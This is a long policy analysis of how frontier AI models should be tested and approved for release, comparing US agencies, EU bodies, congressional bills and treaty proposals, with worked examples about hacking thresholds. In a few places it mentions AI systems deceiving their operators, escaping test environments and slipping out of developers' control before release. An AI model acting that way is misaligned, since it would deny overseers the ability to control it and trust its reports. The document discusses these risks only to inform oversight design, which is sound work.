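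Export controls were a bad fit for the problem with Fable 5. They usually target particular end uses, such as weapons development, and the Commerce Department often explains them publicly in the Federal Register. In this case the department restricted access by nationality, although the concern was what anyone could do with the model. The controls alone would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a foreign engineer at Anthropic who might have been able to repair the safeguards. In practice everyone lost access, including American companies that used the model to defend their networks.

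In the officials' defence, Congress had given them no better legal power to use. If the flaw had been as serious as they believed, waiting for a new law would have been worse than using an awkward old one. Anthropic itself supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, and Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with access to the courts.

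The choice of tool also caused problems abroad. Since 2025 the administration has run a programme to promote exports of American AI, and Ball told Axios that suddenly cutting off all foreign use of the best models showed that decision makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy. At the G7 summit that week, foreign leaders were already discussing how to depend less on American companies. A narrower order, such as one to switch off the hacking features until Anthropic had fixed them, would have allowed harmless foreign uses to continue, such as translation in hospitals.

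## Which national body should set and apply the thresholds

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it was unclear whose agreement a developer needed to release a model. A statute could settle this by naming the bodies that would set the threshold, test models against it, decide on each release, and enforce the decision.

In the hospital example, whoever sets the threshold chooses the limit on added harm and turns it into a pass mark. The testers give Wren its score of eight in ten. Someone then decides whether the filters on a hosted service reduce the harm enough, and someone has to act if the firm publishes the weights anyway.

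Setting thresholds, testing models, deciding on approval and enforcing those decisions suit different people. How much harm to accept is a political question, so someone voters can hold responsible should answer it. A model's score should be the same whichever party is in office, so politicians should find it hard to influence the tester. Whoever decides on approval has to give reasons that will hold up in court, and enforcement takes inspectors and lawyers.

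A single agency that does everything will usually be faster than several bodies sharing the work. If an outside laboratory tests a model, an agency checks the work and a minister decides, the file changes hands twice. If reading it takes five working days each time, the two handovers take ten of the roughly 21 working days in a 30-day review. The delay matters even more in an emergency such as the Friday-evening jailbreak described earlier.

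Separate bodies are better at catching mistakes. Suppose the testers run short of computing power and cut the budget from $10,000 an attempt to $1,000, and Wren's score drops to three in ten. Testers who wrote the threshold themselves can conclude that $1,000 was a reasonable budget, whereas a separate body that wrote it can object that the test didn't follow it. An agency that approved Wren in March also has little reason to look in May for evidence that the safeguards never worked.

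Letting one body both approve releases and impose fines is less of a problem, because a court can review both a refusal and a fine. Courts are much worse at spotting a badly run cyber test, so the law needs to provide some other check on the testers.

### The bodies that could do the work

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can block a release. Britain founded its institute inside the technology ministry, without an act of Parliament. CAISI's position is even less secure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within his department and that a House draft would write it into law. Until Congress passes such a law, a later secretary could presumably close it.

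The Atlantic Council calls CAISI underfunded and notes that it has no confirmed director. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, fewer than the 37 testers estimated earlier for a 30-day review. UK AISI has a longer public record, but it needed five months to build the Zero Energy network. A mandatory regime would need several such networks at once, and would have to replace them as models became too capable for them.

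The European Commission, which can already restrict a model's access to the market, has the strongest powers of any existing candidate. Its AI Office could therefore run an approval regime with fewer legal changes than the other bodies would need, although EU law would still have to make release depend on approval. The Commission would do most of the four jobs itself, so the EU's courts would be the main outside check. It has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it uses them.

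A legislature could also create a new regulator. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, in a bill that would also permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The legislature could give a new body the powers and pay scales the work requires. But the body would start with no testers, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as CAISI and the companies. A Cabinet department would also have little protection from political pressure, since the president can dismiss its head.

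| Body | Power over a release | How it gets models | Capacity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Agreements with developers | More than 30 systems tested in about two years | Works within a ministry |
| CAISI | None | Agreements with developers | About 30 staff | Answers to the Commerce Secretary |
| NSA | Designates covered models but can't block them | Voluntary submissions under the June order | Mostly secret | Part of the Defense Department |
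| EU AI Office | The Commission can restrict market access and impose fines | Legal demand | First formal requests in August 2026 | Part of the Commission |
| New regulator | Whatever its statute grants | Legal demand, if the statute allows it | No staff at the start | Depends on who can dismiss its head |
| Private verifiers | None by themselves | Contracts with developers | Can hire at market pay | Usually earn fees from the firms they check |
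| Publicly funded research centres | None by themselves | Through a government agency | Existing staff and secure sites | No money from developers, but a government sponsor |

### CAISI or the NSA

The Atlantic Council would move the lead role in evaluating models from the NSA to CAISI, because CAISI already evaluates frontier models and evaluation by a standards body under public agreements is more transparent than classified benchmarking.

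Under the Atlantic Council's plan, CAISI would conduct the safety reviews and CISA would supply threat data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, would enforce restrictions only on a written finding from CAISI. Had this rule applied when BIS, which is not mainly a model-testing agency, ordered Fable 5 offline, CAISI would first have had to write down what was wrong with the model, and Anthropic could have responded.

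CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, which weakens the separation between them. A secretary who wanted to restrict a model could pressure CAISI to make the finding and then have BIS act on it. Congress could make this harder by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

The argument for the NSA is that a good cyber threshold depends on things that only intelligence agencies know, such as how many more attacks criminal gangs would attempt with a model's help. The NSA could also test a model on copies of military or power-grid networks whose layouts are secret, and it has experience protecting material as sensitive as a frontier model's weights.

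But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own interest in the result. If it relies on an unpatched flaw in a widely used program, it may prefer that a model able to find that flaw not be released. Its parent department, the Pentagon, also has a dispute with one of the developers, Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the lawsuit over that label was still going on when the Atlantic Council wrote its proposal. Even if the NSA judged Anthropic's models fairly, outsiders couldn't tell, because the benchmark is secret. In August, five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

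The Zero Energy test suggests that the two kinds of body can share the work. UK AISI controlled the test and the report, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA), contributed its knowledge of network defense.

In an American version, the NSA could give CAISI a range for the number of extra attacks and keep its reasons classified. CAISI would then publish a pass mark based on that range. The public couldn't check the range, so a congressional committee with clearance should be able to examine it. The NSA would be much less useful for biology, where a regulator would need the health agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories.

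### Outside assessors

The June order has the NSA both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody with the right expertise outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, are non-profit laboratories that work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts.

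The centres would assess the evaluation standards and the models, while federal agencies with security clearance would keep the final decision. The federal government already vets cloud services in roughly this way. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would also publish criteria for the trusted partners who get early access.

The plan's main strength is that the centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. They also already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but for these reasons considers the burden manageable.

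The centres would be less independent of the government. The Pentagon would choose them, and much of their funding comes from defence work, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. The agencies could also ignore the centres' findings. A rule that sends any disagreement between a centre and an agency to Congress would give the centres more influence without letting them decide.

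Private firms could do the testing instead, and they can hire faster than a government agency. Under the House draft that the Washington Examiner describes, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, which would face penalties of $1 million per violation. The risk is that the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so a strict auditor loses customers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, notes that the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry. An annual report could reveal the problem but would come too late for models the auditors had already passed. It would be better for the regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all large developers pay into.

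*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If developers choose those auditors themselves, a later law will have to break up existing relationships, which may become harder the longer Congress waits.

### What companies would tell a tester that could block them

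An institute that can block a release may learn less from the companies whose models it tests. If UK AISI could have stopped the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, a cautious company in Anthropic's position might have sent only the finished version and had a lawyer check every answer to the testers' questions.

The Atlantic Council raises this problem for CAISI and concludes that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. A statute can require a company to hand over the model, but it can't easily require an engineer to mention which tools and prompts work best. If the testers have to work these out, Wren might take over the network in four attempts out of ten instead of eight and fall below the threshold.

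Giving the release decision to a body other than the testers would make a company only slightly more candid with them, because the company knows that body will see their report. A law could do more by heavily fining developers who hide a dangerous ability, not fining those who report one, and moving those who report early up the approval queue. What a developer reports would still count in the release decision, so a company with a truly dangerous model would keep some reason to stay quiet.

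Another approach is to put the testers inside the company, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* and the draft SAFE AI Act, both discussed below, propose. An examiner who sees internal tests every week depends much less on what the company chooses to send. But examiners who work beside the same engineers for years may come to share their view of the risks, or hope to work for the company later, so the agency would need to rotate them.

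Companies aren't fully open under the present voluntary system either. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told the Senate in September that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. A power to block releases would probably do the most damage to early research on dangers that nobody has defined yet, because testers in that work rely on engineers to point out anything odd. It would do less damage to tests against a published threshold, provided the testers had the model, enough computing power and good tools of their own.

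### The proposals in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed several ways to divide these jobs. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who sets standards and tests | Power over a release | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Fines for developers that don't comply | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Risk board based at NIST; NSA gets the model | None | Introduced in 2026 |
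| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Government could block some unsafe models, subject to a court challenge | Talks stalled in late September; no published text |
| Cantwell's principles | NIST sets standards; government and third parties test | Undecided | No bill text |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Several agencies set hazard levels; federal examiners check safeguards | Not specified | Policy paper |
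| SAFE AI Act | Government sets standards and tests inside companies | Commerce Secretary could block | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers test | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers test; no binding federal standards | Government could block dangerous models | Revised without a Republican sponsor |

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to set up a compulsory testing programme within 90 days, according to *S. 2938* on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter. The department already handles secret information about nuclear weapons, so it could plausibly run nuclear and perhaps biological tests. The case for giving it cyber or AI research tests is weaker. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the senators pressed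 congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling innovation and signalled that the House would not act before the election.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act relies more on the NSA. Developers would have to give the agency access to their models at least 21 days before release, but the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that they would not need its approval or have to fix any problems it found. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that they would hand over the models' weights.

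The text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model by capability, covering any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. This would include Wren despite its size. It might also include Heron, the large translation model, because someone could train it further on software flaws. A regulator would have to say how much modification counts, or the definition would cover nearly every capable model.

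The two bills also set very different minimum fines. Warner's is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, while the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, these are about 0.7% and 7% of sales. A company might choose to pay the lower fine to keep a profitable model on sale.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting.

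Cruz was negotiating his own bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block some releases. Negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz later spoke of "independent judges". Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

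Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles proposed by Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. NIST would set standards, and both the government and outside groups would test models. A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by type of risk. National-security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, and outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. That division seems sensible, since little of what is known about deceptive agents is classified. The principles don't specify how the rules would be enforced, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

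*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, focuses on setting the thresholds. Under its proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards, as the levels for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories do. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

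Involving so many agencies would bring in nearly all the knowledge needed to set a threshold. It could also make the thresholds vague, because the easiest way for six agencies to agree by a deadline is to leave out the numbers. The paper proposes giving federal examiners full access to companies' facilities and models, and limiting them to national security so that they stay out of content moderation and business decisions. But it doesn't specify who could stop a release if an examiner found the safeguards too weak.

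Three newer proposals would give the government power to block models. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the first, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal or external deployment, and CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

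The SAFE AI Act would give most of the work to the Commerce Department, which makes quick action easier but independent checking harder. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would move testing to private verifiers, which creates problems with how the verifiers are paid. Of the three, the MONITOR Act comes closest to an approval regime because it would require developers of advanced models to get permission before release.

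The SAFE AI Act's slow start is a weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would start only after 18 months. At Google's autumn pace of four models in seven weeks, a developer would release about 45 models in that time. Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would first have to hire and train evaluators, but Congress could cover the few largest developers first and add the rest later.

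Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress, which could make Cantwell chair of the Commerce Committee again. Her principles have no legal text yet, but they may then shape a new bill more than the existing drafts do.

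## Giving the institutes authority by treaty

An act of Congress can't stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model abroad. Some researchers therefore want governments to agree by treaty on which models to hold back, and to give the AI safety institutes a say in the decision.

A treaty could set a common threshold, which would stop developers from avoiding approval by releasing from the most lenient country. Suppose one country requires approval for models that succeed at five break-ins out of ten, and its neighbour requires it only at nine. Wren, the small hacking model, scored eight, so its developer could release it from the neighbouring country without approval.

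Countries could also accept one another's tests. The existing network of institutes has ten members. If each required its own 30-day review, a developer would have to wait 300 days for consecutive reviews or support ten teams of testers at once.

The hardest term to agree on is a promise not to profit from another country's caution. If one country holds back a model, a foreign competitor can release a similar one and take the customers. A government that expects this has a reason to approve its own company's model. The promise removes that reason only if each country can check that the other is keeping it.

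### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty they call conditional because a model's development could continue unless institutes found its risks unacceptable and had it paused.

The treaty would apply to models above a compute threshold. The institutes would set the threshold, decide how to count the operations, and adjust both later. They could also add measures other than compute. The paper gives no figure, but the thresholds in the earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would largely determine how many models the institutes had to test.

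Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and governance. Public testers would audit the models, with access to at least some of a model's inner workings as well as its answers. They would test during development, at intervals that the institutes approve, and could require a safety case showing that risks stay below stated levels. Accredited private firms could audit security, checking how well the company protects its models from theft, and governance, examining how it manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar to a governance audit when it visits nuclear plants to read procedures and interview employees.

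The developer would have to convince the institutes that the model poses no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse. If the developer failed, the governments that signed the treaty would have to make sure development paused. To catch secret training runs, cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much computing each one uses. Governments would track chip sales, use remote monitoring to look for data centres, and allow inspections.

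This goes beyond approval of releases, because it applies while a company is still training the model. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would give no exemption to an international research laboratory, which several earlier proposals called for. The scope is probably this broad because a model can escape its developer's control before release. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the paper's authors work, describes the treaty as a way to reduce existential risk, specifically from loss of control.

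The proposal doesn't specify how the institutes would vote, whether anyone could appeal, or who decides that a body counts as an institute. If one objection is enough for a pause, any member can stop any model, but if all the institutes have to agree to a pause, the developer's home institute can always prevent it. One vote per institute would favour some countries. France, for example, would in effect have two votes, because it and the European Union both belong to the present network. A government could also set up an institute that approves every model.

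The paper doesn't define "unacceptable" either, and it quotes UK AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An institute that ordered a pause would therefore also be deciding how much risk to accept, unless the treaty required elected governments to set that limit in advance.

Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would need to recognise one another's results, because a country may give only its own testers the security clearance and deep access that some tests require. This expectation is realistic, but it means an institute would often be judging its own country's leading company or, for a military model, its own government.

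### Control through chips or a cap on training

Haydn Belfield's plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would leave national regulators to decide whether to authorise the release of a high-risk model, based on independent tests. An International AI Agency would write common standards, check that countries follow them, and help countries share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries that the agency had not found compliant from importing large numbers of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield takes this from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

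Chips make good leverage because few companies can produce them. Export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country could avoid this leverage only briefly by stockpiling chips, since newer chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

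But losing access to future chips mainly hurts a country that wants to keep training frontier models. It does nothing about models the country's companies have already published. The scheme would also give the chip-producing countries, above all the United States, a way to punish others for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would restrict training itself. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval beforehand from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries would initially form the council that governs the agreement, and each could veto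 decisions by the agreement's technical body. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

Wren took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Heron, the large translation model, took 4 × 10²⁶, so the agreement would ban both. Most compute screens would miss Wren, but the agreement would catch it without any test. Its drawback is that it would also ban Heron and nearly every new frontier model, unless the technical body made an exception, as it could for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

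Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. That is a good reason to limit compute if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from existing, but a poor one for basing release decisions on compute, because by then testers can examine the finished model.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | International AI Agency with chip controls | MIRI's agreement |
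|---|---|---|---|
| What starts oversight | A compute threshold that the institutes choose | National compute thresholds, around 10²⁶ when Belfield wrote | Training above 10²² operations |
| What an authority can stop | Development of a model | Release, through national regulators | A training run |
| Who decides | The institutes, under no stated voting rule | National regulators, which the agency monitors | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree |
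| Penalty for a country that breaks the rules | Not specified | Loss of advanced chips | Sanctions and, in the extreme, disruption of its AI projects |
| China's position | Must join | Probably outside | A founding member with a veto |

### When two institutes disagree

Suppose a treaty adopts the threshold from the hospital example and bans publishing the weights of any model that takes over the simulated network in at least half of its attempts. A company in country A wants to publish the weights of a model called Kestrel. Country A's institute would find that Kestrel succeeds in 30% of its attempts, while country B's institute, using different tools and a different network, would find that it succeeds in 70%. By the earlier formula, Kestrel would add $150 million of harm a year if A's figure is right and $350 million if B's is, against a limit of $250 million.

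Neither institute has necessarily made a mistake. If a model's true success rate is 50%, it will succeed three times or fewer in 17% of ten-run tests, and seven times or more in another 17%.

Under mutual recognition, A's institute tests Kestrel, B accepts the result, and the company publishes the weights. This is quick and takes only one test, but because B never runs its own, nobody learns that its result would have been different. If B's figure is right, criminals everywhere get a model that exceeds the limit by $100 million a year, and B's hospitals suffer some of the damage.

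Mutual recognition also tempts developers to look for a lenient tester. If passing a ten-run test means succeeding fewer than five times, a model with a true success rate of 70% would pass about 5% of the time. If its developer could apply to ten institutes and use the best result, that chance would rise to 38%. The treaty should therefore assign each model to one institute and make every result binding.

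Letting any institute block a release causes the opposite error. A model with a true success rate of 30% is below the threshold but would fail a single ten-run test 15% of the time. If ten institutes each ran that test, at least one would fail the model 80% of the time.

In joint testing, the two institutes agree on the network, the tools, the budget and the number of runs before they start. If Kestrel then succeeds in 17 of 30 runs, it fails the test, and both countries have the same evidence. They may disagree about the test's design, but that is easier to settle before anyone knows the result. The British and American institutes have already tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, so close allies can manage the practical difficulties. Countries that distrust each other would be much less willing to reveal their secret test networks.

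Joint testing doesn't help when the institutes agree on a score but disagree about what it means. One institute might consider a high score on biology questions alarming, while another might want a laboratory study before deciding.

In a central decision, both institutes send their results to a council that decides for every member. The company gets one answer, which depends on the voting rule. If blocking Kestrel takes a unanimous vote, A can protect its company. If approval takes a unanimous vote, B can stop Kestrel, perhaps to help a competitor of its own. A majority vote avoids both problems, but the countries with the strongest AI companies may refuse to join a council that can outvote them. MIRI's design addresses this by giving the United States and China vetoes, which would suit a treaty whose main purpose is prohibition.

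A release treaty could combine these methods according to whether a mistake can be undone. For a hosted model, members could accept the home institute's test and ask for a joint one later if they had doubts. For open weights, the treaty could give the other members two weeks to read the full report and demand a joint test before the weights are published. B would then have a chance to act on Kestrel before its weights became public.

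### What aviation regulators do

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements for issuing them meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets those standards but doesn't certify or ground aircraft. The authority in the country where the aircraft was designed does most of the technical review, and other authorities decide how much of it to repeat.

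A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others, which both Scholefield and colleagues and Belfield discuss, would copy part of this for AI. An international body would certify countries instead of individual models, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Trade penalties may be a good choice, because research that Scholefield and colleagues cite found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

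When the Boeing 737 MAX's certificate turned out to be wrong, some foreign regulators acted before the United States, which had issued it. China grounded the aircraft the day after its second fatal crash, in March 2019, the European Union followed a day later, and the United States a day after that. The European regulator then did its own review of Boeing's changes and let the aircraft return about ten weeks after the American regulator did.

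Mutual recognition survived this failure partly because each country could immediately stop relying on it. A country that bans an aircraft from its airspace protects its people on the ground from that aircraft. But a country that rejects the test of an open-weight model after publication gets almost no protection, since attackers can run the model anywhere. Unlike aviation agreements, an AI treaty therefore needs to let countries object before release. Aviation regulators also have long accident records and common methods, while the AI institutes have only begun to build theirs.

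### The institutes' present role

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In its 2024 mission statement, the network described its members as "technical organisations". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a sharper focus on the science of testing.

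The network finished its first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's full ability, keeping logs and making results comparable. This helps prepare for mutual recognition, because institutes that follow the same method are less likely to disagree about a model like Kestrel. But the guidance doesn't oblige any member to accept another's result, and the network has no role in approving models. Its members' governments would have to give it one, and the network's new name suggests that they have been moving towards measurement and away from regulation.

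Events in September 2026 showed how easily one government can interrupt even voluntary cooperation. On 24 September, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report the next day. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, saying that only certain US organisations could have it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

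A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". Negotiators could accommodate the first reason by giving the home country a fixed head start, such as the first ten days of a 30-day review. The second is harder to reconcile with any treaty, because it implies that access to a model belongs to the developer's country.

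On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so the United States was willing to share even a model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, which is encouraging for joint testing. But UK AISI lost its access because of a request and regained it because officials changed their minds, and neither change involved a law or an agreement. A treaty that made Britain rely on American models' test results would have to oblige the United States to allow access, and would have to specify what happens if it refuses.

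Getting the United States to accept such an obligation would be difficult. Ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and by early December Congress had not even passed a domestic law on testing. Scholefield and colleagues admit that their treaty may require the public and politicians to see the risk differently, which might happen only after AI has caused concrete harm. They therefore recommend compulsory incident reports as an early step. The White House's AI task force moved in that direction on 9 October, when it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

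### China and other countries outside the treaty

Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty would work only if both the United States and China joined. China isn't in the network of institutes. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, it had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. A treaty would have to settle which of them could test models on China's behalf, and whether the other members would trust the results.

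Belfield thought China would probably stay out of the proposed agency because of general hostility between China and the United States, China's objection to American chip controls, and worries in the United States and allied countries about Chinese espionage. Leaving China out makes agreement easier, and the chip controls that already exclude China would give other countries a reason to join. Belfield added that the chip agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by meeting the agency's standards. But China has little reason to accept foreign inspections in return for chips if it expects to make good enough ones itself. In 2024, Belfield judged that China was years or even decades away from doing so.

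Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. These rough guesses are about halting development, not release, but they suggest how much more a release treaty could achieve with China than without it. If members hold back a model capable of cyberattacks that close hospitals, six months gives hospitals some time to fix their networks, but would help much less against a biological weapon.

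Chinese companies' open-weight models make the problem worse. A treaty can stop members' companies from publishing such models and can bar cloud providers from hosting unapproved ones. These rules would keep most businesses from using unapproved models, but a criminal could still download the weights and run them on rented or stolen computers in a country outside the treaty.

Because nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, the MIRI agreement would instead limit further training of older models to 10²³ operations. That would ban the training in one of the earlier examples, in which a company used 10²⁴ operations to train a downloaded model for hacking. But a group with 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, could reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks if the chips ran at full speed. The limit would make large improvements difficult, but a small team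 could still strip a model's safeguards or train it on a narrow skill.

If China did not join the treaty, the members could at least share the work of testing foreign open-weight models on the day they are released. UK AISI could test the models on its simulated networks while another institute checked whether they help with biological weapons, and both could tell hospitals and software companies what to fix first. The institutes need no new authority for this, since anyone can download the models.

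## How often to revise the thresholds

Compute thresholds quickly go out of date because treaties and statutes take years to negotiate, while developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Suppose a law requires a test above 10²⁶ operations because models of that size can break into company networks. If better methods later produce the same ability with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the law won't cover the new models. A capability threshold doesn't have this problem, because a model that takes over the simulated network in five attempts out of ten is just as useful to a criminal gang however little compute its developer used to train it.

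### What a capability regime still has to revise

Four parts of such a regime do go out of date:

- The screening threshold usually counts compute, so it falls behind as training methods improve.
- Tests stop being informative once models pass them every time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, so that network can't show whether a later model is better.
- The elicitation effort has to keep up with attackers' tools and budgets. A test budget in dollars, like the $10,000 per attempt in the hospital example, buys more running time as prices fall. A budget in tokens stays the same while real attackers can afford more.
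- The capability threshold itself should move if hospitals' defences, the number of attackers or the other models available to them change.

In the hospital example, suppose better monitoring cuts a model's success rate against real networks from one-tenth of its test score to one-twentieth. The added harm per year is then $250 million times the test score, so only a model that succeeds every time on the test would reach the government's limit of $250 million. The regulator could therefore raise the pass mark well above five in ten without accepting more harm. If police instead find that gangs would make 2,000 extra attempts a year, not 1,000, the pass mark should fall from five in ten to one in four.

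The right response is less clear when other dangerous models become available. Suppose a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that passes the test, and most of the gangs start using it. The next model might then lead to only 100 extra attempts a year. It would add at most $50 million of harm by the earlier formula, and no later model would need approval. But the hospitals would be in more danger than before, and the regulator would be loosening the rule because one developer had been reckless. As with the choice of baseline, it makes more sense to leave the threshold alone, at least until defences catch up.

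### How fast a compute threshold decays

If the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every *h* months, a developer needs half as much after *h* months and a quarter as much after 2*h*. After *t* months, the compute needed is:

C = C₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If C₀, the number of operations needed to reach a capability at the start, is 10²⁶ and the requirement halves every eight months, the same capability takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two.

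| Time since the start | Compute needed if it halves every 8 months | Compute needed if it halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that is reviewed once a year will be out of date before each review. By then, a developer could reach the original capability with as little as 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations and avoid the test. Reviews every six months would narrow that gap. With reviews every two years, a developer would eventually need only an eighth of the threshold, or a 64th if the halving time were four months.

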